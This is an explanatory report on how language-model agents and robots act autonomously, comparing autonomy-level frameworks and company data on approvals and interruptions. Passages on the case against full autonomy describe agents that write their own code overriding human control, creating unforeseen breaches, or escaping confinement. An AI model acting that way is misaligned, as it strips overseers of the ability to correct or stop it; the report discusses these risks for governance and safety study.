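# How far language-model agents act autonomously, and what embodied systems add

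## What is a language-model agent, and what changes when it has a body?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until the task is over. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and now usually images, and produces text. On its own it answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop. A surrounding program supplies both. The AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who heard the definition at one of the company's conferences.

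Many of these agents, usually called software agents, act only through software. They run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and send email. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. An embodied system, such as a factory arm, a home robot or a driverless car, is a machine with sensors and motors that moves things in the physical world. The categories overlap, because a language-model agent can direct a robot.

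The word "agent" is older than language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. There, an agent is any function that takes an observation and returns an action. The action can be a keystroke or the swing of an arm, so the same loop of observation and action can describe both.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose someone finds a missed-delivery notice and tells a software agent to book another delivery. The program around the model, called the scaffold, starts by assembling a prompt. In Codex, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt includes standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. For the parcel, the tools might be an email search, a calendar and a web browser.

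The model receives this prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as search the mailbox for a tracking number. The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Once the prompt contains the tracking number, the model's next output may be a call to open the carrier's website. Each cycle of output, tool call and result is called a step.

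*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives the step a formal statement. The state at step $t$ is $s_t = (P, h_t)$, where $P$ is the task prompt and $h_t$ is the history of all earlier actions and observations. The agent picks its action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current state. Two parts combine to make up that policy:

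$$\pi = f(\pi_{\text{model}},\ \pi_{\text{scaffold}})$$

The term $\pi_{\text{model}}$ is the model's contribution, and $\pi_{\text{scaffold}}$ covers how the surrounding program words the prompt, where it routes tool calls, and what it keeps in memory. The environment then returns an observation, $h_t$ grows, and the cycle repeats. Since both terms enter the formula, a success rate measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Tools count as part of the environment, so a robot arm can replace a web browser without changing the formula.

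The terminology is less settled than the mechanism. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that in many products "harness" covers both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. For most purposes, it is enough to use "scaffold" in the wide sense, to mean everything around the model that makes it an agent.

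A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including every tool call and result. It can end in a false statement. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying that a flight is booked, but it succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation. In the parcel example, the agent succeeded only if the carrier's system contains a request with a confirmation number.

Trajectories can also outgrow the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request. Codex resends the whole history at every step, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although reusing earlier computation keeps the amount of computation closer to linear. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it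 with a shorter list of items. The model can't use any detail missing from that list unless the agent looks it up again.

### The same loop with cameras and motors

*Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes the cycle a robot follows when it acts. For a home robot told to clear a table, the task sets a goal and some constraints. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, and a model uses the measurements to choose an action, such as picking up the nearest bowl. A low-level controller, which is fast, narrow software, converts the action into motor commands and corrects them as new measurements of the joint positions come in. The motors move, the cameras take new images, and the model chooses again.

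Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this likeness in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*. Their system, Thea, runs a coding agent's loop inside a robot, with tools for driving to a place, grasping an object and opening a drawer. The loop needed hardly any change, but the team had to build two things that software already provides.

A coding agent can open a file and get its exact contents, whereas a robot gets only a partial view of its surroundings, depending on where its cameras point. Thea therefore keeps a running inventory of objects, with each object's rough position, a confidence level and the time the robot last saw it.

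The other is a report of whether each action worked. A computer command returns a code for success or failure, but nothing reports whether a gripper is holding the cup after it closes. Gao and colleagues add that even when a grasp is known to have failed, the cause is unclear. It may have been an outdated position estimate, the wrong grip for the object, or a late movement. Thea uses a separate vision model to judge the result from camera images after every attempt to handle something. In a test on 90 moments from three robots, the model was right 93.3% of the time. It made only the harmful kind of error, counting 6.7% of failed actions and 13.3% of unfinished ones as successes.

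Wang and colleagues also worked out what such a judge is worth. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ steps in a row succeed with probability $p^n$. Let the robot try each step up to $k$ times, with a judge that is right with probability $\alpha$. A step now ends in a real and recognised success with probability

$$p^* = p\,\alpha \cdot \frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

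where $r$ is the chance that the judge orders another try. With $p = 0.8$, five steps without checking succeed 33% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.93$ and up to five tries per step, the figure is 91%. Wang and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since a robot that learns why it failed can adjust its next attempt. But the formula also assumes that a next attempt is possible. It has no term for a glass in pieces on the floor, and for a robot among breakable things that omission could outweigh the adjustment.

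They write that the underlying problem is that the physical world has "no sandbox and no undo". A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer that limits what a program can touch. Thea instead checks before acting. It makes one tool call at a time, and before the base moves, it takes a fresh reading of the distance to obstacles and shortens or blocks the motion if there is too little room. Software agents are not always fully protected either. Codex's sandbox covers only its own command-line tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent that submits a form on a carrier's website has also acted outside any sandbox on the user's machine.

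An agent with a body also has to keep up with physical events. A web page usually stays the same while a software agent waits for the model's next output, but a legged robot that waits in mid-stride falls over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate needed to control such a robot's joints in real time at about 83 commands a second. The language models used in the paper produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is at least 200 times too slow.

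### What moves the robot

Developers have dealt with that gap in several ways, and the differences matter whenever someone describes a robot as autonomous.

In the planner arrangement, a language model decides what to do and other software controls the movement. In Thea, for example, the language model calls a grasping tool, and a trained movement model or a control program then carries out the grasp. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) traces this division of labour to systems from 2018 to 2021 in which language and vision models interpreted instructions and scenes while hand-built controllers still determined the robot's behaviour.

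Berman and colleagues tested how well language models do without such help. The models directly controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a ready-trained movement model, though the pair still scored somewhat below the movement model alone. The strongest language models did provide some help on tasks that the movement model could not do by itself. Two months later, Isola (2026) wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that newer models such as Fable and Astra were beginning to overcome the old limits. He compares the language model to a puppeteer because it runs in a data centre and could direct any connected robot without new hardware in the robot. He acknowledges that robots controlled this way still perform well below purpose-built systems and that the delay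 between commands remains long.

A vision-language-action model removes the division. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly, usually in short sequences. Its loop consists of images and movements, with no tool calls and often no text. It has no built-in signal that a job is done, which is one reason to put a planner above it. The two are easy to combine, and one of the movement models behind Thea's grasping tool is a vision-language-action model.

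In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while watching its camera feed, typically with hand controllers or a headset. A teleoperated robot may look as capable on video as an autonomous one, but a person is making the decisions. Teleoperation is also a common source of training data, since a recording of a person steering a robot through a chore pairs images with the right movements.

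An embodied assistant, a robot that takes everyday requests in ordinary language, can combine a language model that interprets the request with a vision-language-action model that handles the dishes, and a remote operator may take over when the robot is stuck. A driverless car is also an embodied system, but generally no language-model agent is in charge of it. Dedicated driving software turns camera and other sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. This software is closer to a vision-language-action model than to a language-model planner, except that its instruction is a destination. Some driverless-car operators also have remote staff who can advise a stuck car.

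### Two errands, and where they become irreversible

The rules in *Redelivery*, a United States Postal Service help page, provide a realistic version of the parcel example.

| Rebooking a missed delivery | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Find the tracking number | Nothing to undo |
| Check that the parcel qualifies for redelivery | Nothing to undo |
| Compare the user's calendar with the date the parcel goes back | Nothing to undo |
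| Submit a redelivery request | Yes, until the day before the redelivery |
| Submit a return-to-sender request by mistake | **No** |
| Let the carrier set out on the chosen day | **No** |
| Save the confirmation number and report to the user | A correction can follow |

USPS allows one redelivery request per parcel, and only to the original address. If the agent picks a day when nobody can sign, the request is used up and the user has to collect the parcel from the post office. If it picks the last possible day, a failed attempt sends the parcel back to the sender. If the agent does nothing, the parcel also goes back when the holding period ends, usually after 15 days for mail that needs a signature.

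For the other errand, imagine a table with two bowls, a half-full glass, an empty bottle and a letter.

| Clearing a table | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Identify the objects | Nothing to undo |
| Decide what to wash, what to discard and what to leave | Yes, until the robot acts on it |
| Drive up to the table | Yes, **unless it hits something** |
| Grasp an object | Yes, **unless it breaks or spills** |
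| Carry it | Yes, **unless it falls** |
| Put a bowl in the drying basket | Yes |
| Drop the bottle in the bin | Yes, until someone empties the bin |
| Check the table and report to the user | A correction can follow |

Researchers test robots on similar chores. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes clearing rubbish from a coffee table, and the task counts as complete only when every item is in the correct bin and the robot has let go of it. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a two-armed robot moves bowls from a table to a drying basket, passing each from one hand to the other. Sometimes the receiving gripper fails to catch the rim, and the bowl falls when the other gripper lets go.

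In Thea's log of a desk clean-up, throwing away one empty juice bottle took 14 steps. The agent waited for the desk to be unoccupied, loaded a page of written tidying rules, classed the bottle as rubbish and left a laptop and a charging power bank alone. It then sent the absent user a message saying what it would do, and went ahead without waiting for an answer. That seems reasonable for an empty bottle, but it would not be for the letter on the table.

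A second survey, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), recommends that a robot check its planned action and resolve any doubts before an irreversible step. This works well for the parcel errand, where the risky step is easy to identify and a scaffold can ask the user to confirm just before the form is submitted. The robot at the table can likewise wait for approval before it discards something. It can't do this with a slipping glass, because a grasp that was harmless on one attempt can have irreversible results on the next, and the robot may find out only after its fingers have closed.

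## What counts as acting autonomously?

People call a system autonomous if it acts without asking its user, as when an agent rebooks a parcel delivery on its own, if it can finish a job without help, if someone has given it the access and authority to act, or if it picks its own goals. These properties often occur together, but a system can have one without another.

An agent needs very little ability or access to act without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may work through large volumes of sums in the background all day, unsupervised, but it can't do anything else.

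A capable agent isn't necessarily autonomous, either. A coding agent that can fix a fault from start to finish still does nothing on its own if its scaffold requires approval for every command.

Authority is another separate factor. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) contrast a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. Both could pick the same trades, but someone has given the second one access to the account.

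A Waymo driverless car brakes and changes lanes without anyone's approval, but the passenger chooses the destination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Waymo below their top level of goal complexity, which they reserve for agents that can generate their own goals without limit.

An older textbook meaning of autonomy concerns where a system's behaviour comes from. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that standard, a factory arm that repeats a hand-programmed weld unattended for years has little autonomy. Most current schemes for grading autonomy focus instead on how much people still have to do.

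### Five roles for the user

Such schemes go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). For language-model agents, TrustX adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each level takes its name from the role left to the user. Applied to the parcel errand, the levels look like this:

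| Level | User's role | What the user does | The parcel errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user works through the carrier's website and has the agent look up the tracking number |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any point | The user picks a day while the agent fills in the form, and either can finish it |
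| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but can't take the controls | The agent runs the errand and asks which days would suit |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and clears blockages | The agent picks Thursday and asks for a yes before submitting |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log; can switch the agent off | The agent submits the request and records the confirmation number |

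The line between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is the hardest to see. Feng and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes a research report. At level 3 it asks the user what the report should be like, and at level 4 it proposes a format and asks the user to confirm it. Their examples, which reflect products as of June 2025, include the coding agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at level 5.

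Their central claim is that the developer chooses the level. All five versions of their report-writing agent have the same model, tools and environment, and differ only in when the agent turns to the user. A very capable agent can run at level 1, and a weak one can run at level 5 if its task is simple and well defined. So a better model is not in itself a reason to remove approvals. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this into a procedure that rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. The capability rating sets the maximum permission rating, but an organisation can always choose a lower one.

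Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a helper gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

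But if a developer puts a stronger model into the same agent and leaves every approval rule as it was, the agent may pass with less help and earn a higher level, although its design hasn't changed. The test measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition is about how much involvement its design calls for, and an agent can easily need help that it never asks for.

### Who takes over, and where

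The best-known levels of automation are for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It covers two matters that the five user roles do not address.

One way to judge autonomy is by who must take over when something goes wrong. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road and be prepared to take control at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within certain limits, but the driver must be ready to step in. At Level 4, the system needs no driver within its limits.

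The levels of driving automation also depend on where the system may run. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no limits on this. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A parcel agent could have similar limits, such as one carrier's website, one address and no payments.

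SAE International assigns levels by the role each party is designed to have, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. By the same logic, a user who clicks yes to every request without reading it is still an approver. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of their level 4.

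The US standards institute NIST took a different approach for robots and vehicles with nobody aboard. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) has three axes:

- **Human independence** is how far the system can do without people.
- **Mission complexity** covers such things as time limits, required precision and coordination with others.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, moving objects and radio interference, among other things.

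The framework's working group uses the example of a washing machine to explain the two extra axes. The machine needs no human interaction during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous for that reason. The score on each axis is a weighted average of more detailed scores. The group considered combining the three axis scores into a single number but thought this would probably oversimplify.

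It also suggested that risk rises with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do, on any of the axes. A robot that works well in an empty corridor may therefore become dangerous in a crowded kitchen, even if its degree of independence stays the same.

### Objections to a single ladder

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *INSYTE* that a single scale of autonomy levels combines properties that vary independently, so the same number can mean different things. For example, a Level 3 car has a human ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. A low number can also make a system look safe even though its surroundings change quickly or its designers specified its behaviour only loosely. Names can mislead too, and Porter and colleagues cite evidence that calling a Level 2 feature "Autopilot" leads users to overestimate its safety.

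One scheme scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight properties. The first four are how loosely its designers specified its behaviour, how well it adapts, and the breadth and depth of its tasks. The other four are the variety of its surroundings, how fast they change, and its independence from intervention and from oversight. These scores allow $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, different profiles. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme and rated how easy and useful it was, but their ratings don't show whether two people would give the same system the same scores.

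For agents, the most useful part is the distinction between intervention and oversight. A system may rarely need correcting even though the law still requires someone to watch it. A home robot may get stuck and need help every hour, yet have nobody watching it in between.

It makes sense to speak of degrees of autonomy when an agent runs an errand, because an errand contains many actions, and a user may approve one and leave the rest to the agent. A writer in the aviation magazine eVTOL News argues that autonomy has no degrees. On this view, a system either performs a task autonomously or is supervised, and it is autonomous only once a user has delegated the authority. That is persuasive for a single action.

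Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it has no oversight or control. Two other dimensions are goal complexity, which is how involved the agent's goals are, and generality, which is how many kinds of task it can handle.

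The remaining dimension, efficacy, depends on how much an agent can change and where it acts. The environment may be simulated, mediated (people carry out what the agent proposes), or physical. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in all three. For an agent that can change something, the score rises by one with each step from simulated to mediated to physical, and by one with each further step up in impact. An agent with small powers in the physical world therefore scores E.3, the same as one with sweeping powers in a simulation.

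| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the car higher on autonomy and efficacy, and the software agent, which is built on a 2024 model, higher on generality.

Porter and colleagues object that this scheme merges intervention with oversight and does not account for how much physical environments differ. The scheme also does not properly cover actions in live software. An agent that deletes a company's customer records needs no human to carry out the deletion, and it moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated category and add that it can act more directly by calling other programs. Today's software agents normally act in this more direct way.

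### Four hard cases

The schemes differ most on cases their designers didn't have in mind. The table applies their definitions to four such cases. SAE International's levels cover only road vehicles, so that row is an analogy.

| | Coding agent, all approvals off | Agent that stops to ask | Team of agents, one human supervisor | Humanoid secretly driven by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, or 5 if it has no way to ask for anything | Level 3 if it wants preferences, 4 if it wants a yes | A separate level for each agent and its user | No clear level |
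| SAE International | Level 4 within firm limits; Level 2 if someone must watch for errors | Level 3 if waiting is dangerous, 4 if it is harmless | No level for a team | Remote driving |
| NIST | Fully autonomous within a defined scope | Semi-autonomous | Human-supervised | Teleoperation |
| Porter and colleagues | Intervention up to 5, if it truly needs none; oversight 3 if someone checks the result | Intervention 2, oversight 2 | Intervention 4 if help is occasional; oversight 1 with regular checks | Intervention 0, oversight 0 |
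| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4, or A.5 with no oversight at all | A.3 | A.4 if the supervisor handles only exceptions | A.0 |

Letting a coding agent act without asking for approval makes it more independent but no more capable. Under the scheme of Feng and colleagues, this design change raises its autonomy level. Porter and colleagues also consider whether the system needs intervention, so an agent that keeps breaking the program it is meant to repair would score low no matter how few questions it asked.

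When an agent stops to ask a person for help, it matters whether waiting creates a danger or only a delay. Newly Possible separates trips on which a person may have to drive to maintain safety from trips on which a person may have to drive to reach the destination. A software agent waiting for an answer about a delivery date is usually like the second kind of trip, because the errand is only delayed. A robot that stops to ask while a glass is slipping from its gripper is like the first, because the glass may fall before anyone answers.

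Teams of agents are hard to classify because Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the request, including another agent. By their definition, a worker agent that checks every step with a lead agent has low autonomy, even if no person sees those checks. Yet the team as a whole could be at level 5 relative to its human supervisor. NIST's 2008 volume of definitions for its framework is more helpful here because it describes a supervisor who monitors one or more robots, sets their missions and can assign a separate operator to one that needs help.

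Any scheme built around the user can misclassify the humanoid. A customer who asks it to clear the table and then only watches would appear to be an observer at level 5, although a hidden person is controlling every movement. The other schemes avoid this problem because they count control by any person, not just the user. In its 2021 revision, SAE International also added separate terms for remote driving and remote assistance, which helps classify robots that a distant person only advises.

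### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks tools and their inputs, and decides whether the program runs another step. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

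They then considered how handing over control affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, such as the amount of help a user gets, but so do many risks, partly because errors build on one another over several steps. The argument draws on research literature, product descriptions and news reports, and doesn't include measured rates of harm at each level of autonomy.

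The step to the top level is crucial for security. Below it, developers control what code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw, and it may override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy to offset these risks, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

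"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines "fully autonomous" in two ways. Its table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Its text restricts the term to systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The argument is better with the narrower meaning, because the objection then applies to agents without limits, whether or not anyone approves their individual actions.

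Others reply that the risk depends on the task and its limits. Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. Requiring a user's approval may add little safety. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that first needs a single click from its user.

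The reply is right that we can infer little about harm from an agent's level of autonomy alone, as the calculator agent shows. But the argument works only if the agent stays within its limits, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about very capable agents escaping confinement. The argument is also weaker for embodied systems, because a developer can reset a simulated kitchen after every mistake but not a real one. Mitchell and colleagues' objection still applies to an agent that has broad access and can get around its own limits.

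### A working definition

From here on, autonomy means the degree to which a system decides and acts without a human directing or approving each action. The human may be a user, a supervisor or a hidden operator, and approval from another agent doesn't count as human approval. Capability is what the system can do when allowed to try, and authority is the access and permission people have given it. People set the goals unless stated otherwise. A useful description of a system also includes its task, its operating limits and who has to take over, because the same degree of autonomy can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

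## How much are deployed software agents left to do on their own?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that a coding agent in everyday use typically works for less than a minute before it stops.

Anthropic used two sets of records. The first, sessions of Claude Code, shows pieces of work from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is software engineering. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Anthropic's models. These calls cover many more uses, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions, so each call appears without the rest of its run. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude, the company's own model, labelled each call for risk, autonomy and human involvement.

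### How long an agent works before it stops

A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

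The figure then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because many newcomers joined as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space adds that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. Harder jobs lengthen a turn, but using a faster model or splitting the job among several agents shortens it. The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. They leave out automated runs, where agents probably have the most autonomy.

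An agent can work through a long turn without deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the user or the agent. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. That division makes the typical user something like a collaborator, level 2 of the five user roles.

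### Approving less, interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, which suggests they were still paying attention.

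The two trends are compatible. A user who approves every command can refuse it before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt later. With approvals off, interrupting is the main way to correct the agent while it works. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users move from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. It adds that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

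Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run on its own.

People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

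*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports newer figures from one week of interactive sessions with Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Only 15.8% of the agent's tool calls needed the user's permission, and the approval rate for those was 97.1%, which works out to about one refusal per 220 tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned off all approvals from the start. For Claude Code, the consumer technology site Techlicious cites an approval rate of 93%.

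Approval rates this high could mean that the agents rarely propose anything objectionable, or that users have stopped reading the requests. Giri and Raina worry about the second possibility. Amazon responded in November 2026 by having a language model review actions that the user's permission rules don't cover. In a trial among Amazon's own staff, about 30% of actions went through this review, which passed about 2% of those, or about 0.6% of all actions, on to a person. Since approval by another model doesn't count as human approval, the change makes Kiro more autonomous, even for a user who has never turned approvals off.

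### What agents do with their tool calls

On the public interface, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Its labels of no involvement were nearly always right. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

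Irreversible actions made up only one tool call in 125, but a single run can contain hundreds of calls. In the parcel errand, nearly all the calls would be harmless look-ups, but one mistaken return-to-sender request would still lose the parcel. Anthropic sampled calls rather than whole runs, so we can't tell from its data how many runs included an irreversible action.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample probably overstates software's share of all agents in use, because coding involves long chains of calls. The averages still depend heavily on a field in which people can test the work before they release it.

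Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A mistake there could injure someone if the chemicals were real, but Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

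### Could models handle more than people give them?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and it calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. If capability alone determined their length, it should have jumped with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

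Anthropic also cites tests by the evaluation group METR that put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. By contrast, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR's figure is weak, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The five hours are how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran. An agent that works about seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in one 42-minute turn, so the figures are consistent with there being no gap. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, and few people would leave an agent alone with important work if it failed half the time.

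Models improved over the months the staff figures cover, so people may have intervened less because there was less to correct. In that case, autonomy rose along with capability. The smooth growth of the longest turns is better evidence that something besides new models contributed, but product improvements and a changing mix of users could also have caused that growth.

The June study gives some evidence that agents still depend on the person directing them. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, even after adjustment for the kind of work and its estimated value. Experts' prompts also led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices' prompts. Agents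 may be able to do more unaided for experts partly because experts tell them precisely what to do.

Kiro's approval rate fits Anthropic's claim better, since users approved nearly every action they were asked about. But the rate doesn't measure how much damage the refused actions would have done, and stopping a few serious ones could justify all the prompts.

All these figures come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's data cover only its own models, one of which assigned the labels, and Anthropic can't see whether customers review an agent's work afterwards. A more direct test would be to give similar users the same tasks under different approval settings and compare the results. For now, the overhang is plausible for code with good tests, where mistakes are found quickly. The case for it is much weaker in medicine, law or finance, where checking the work can take considerable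 effort.

### Personal agents that start work unasked

Coding agents usually wait for a prompt, but personal agents, which act through a user's email, calendar and other accounts, can start without one. OpenAI launched its personal agent, Dots, in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot and then receiving useful observations without asking for anything.

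OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot does without being asked. It may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch websites for suitable apartments. If a television the user has bought drops in price, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only after the user approves.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for each purchase an agent makes. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). For other actions, much depends on the user's settings. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can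 pause it at any time.

Meta's Muse agent, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, can book travel, shop and send email, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). It can also launch other agents and build its own tools. But it asks the user before sending an email or spending money, the marketing news site PPC Land reports. At shops that don't accept the payment service Link, Muse pays with a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, according to the payments company Stripe.

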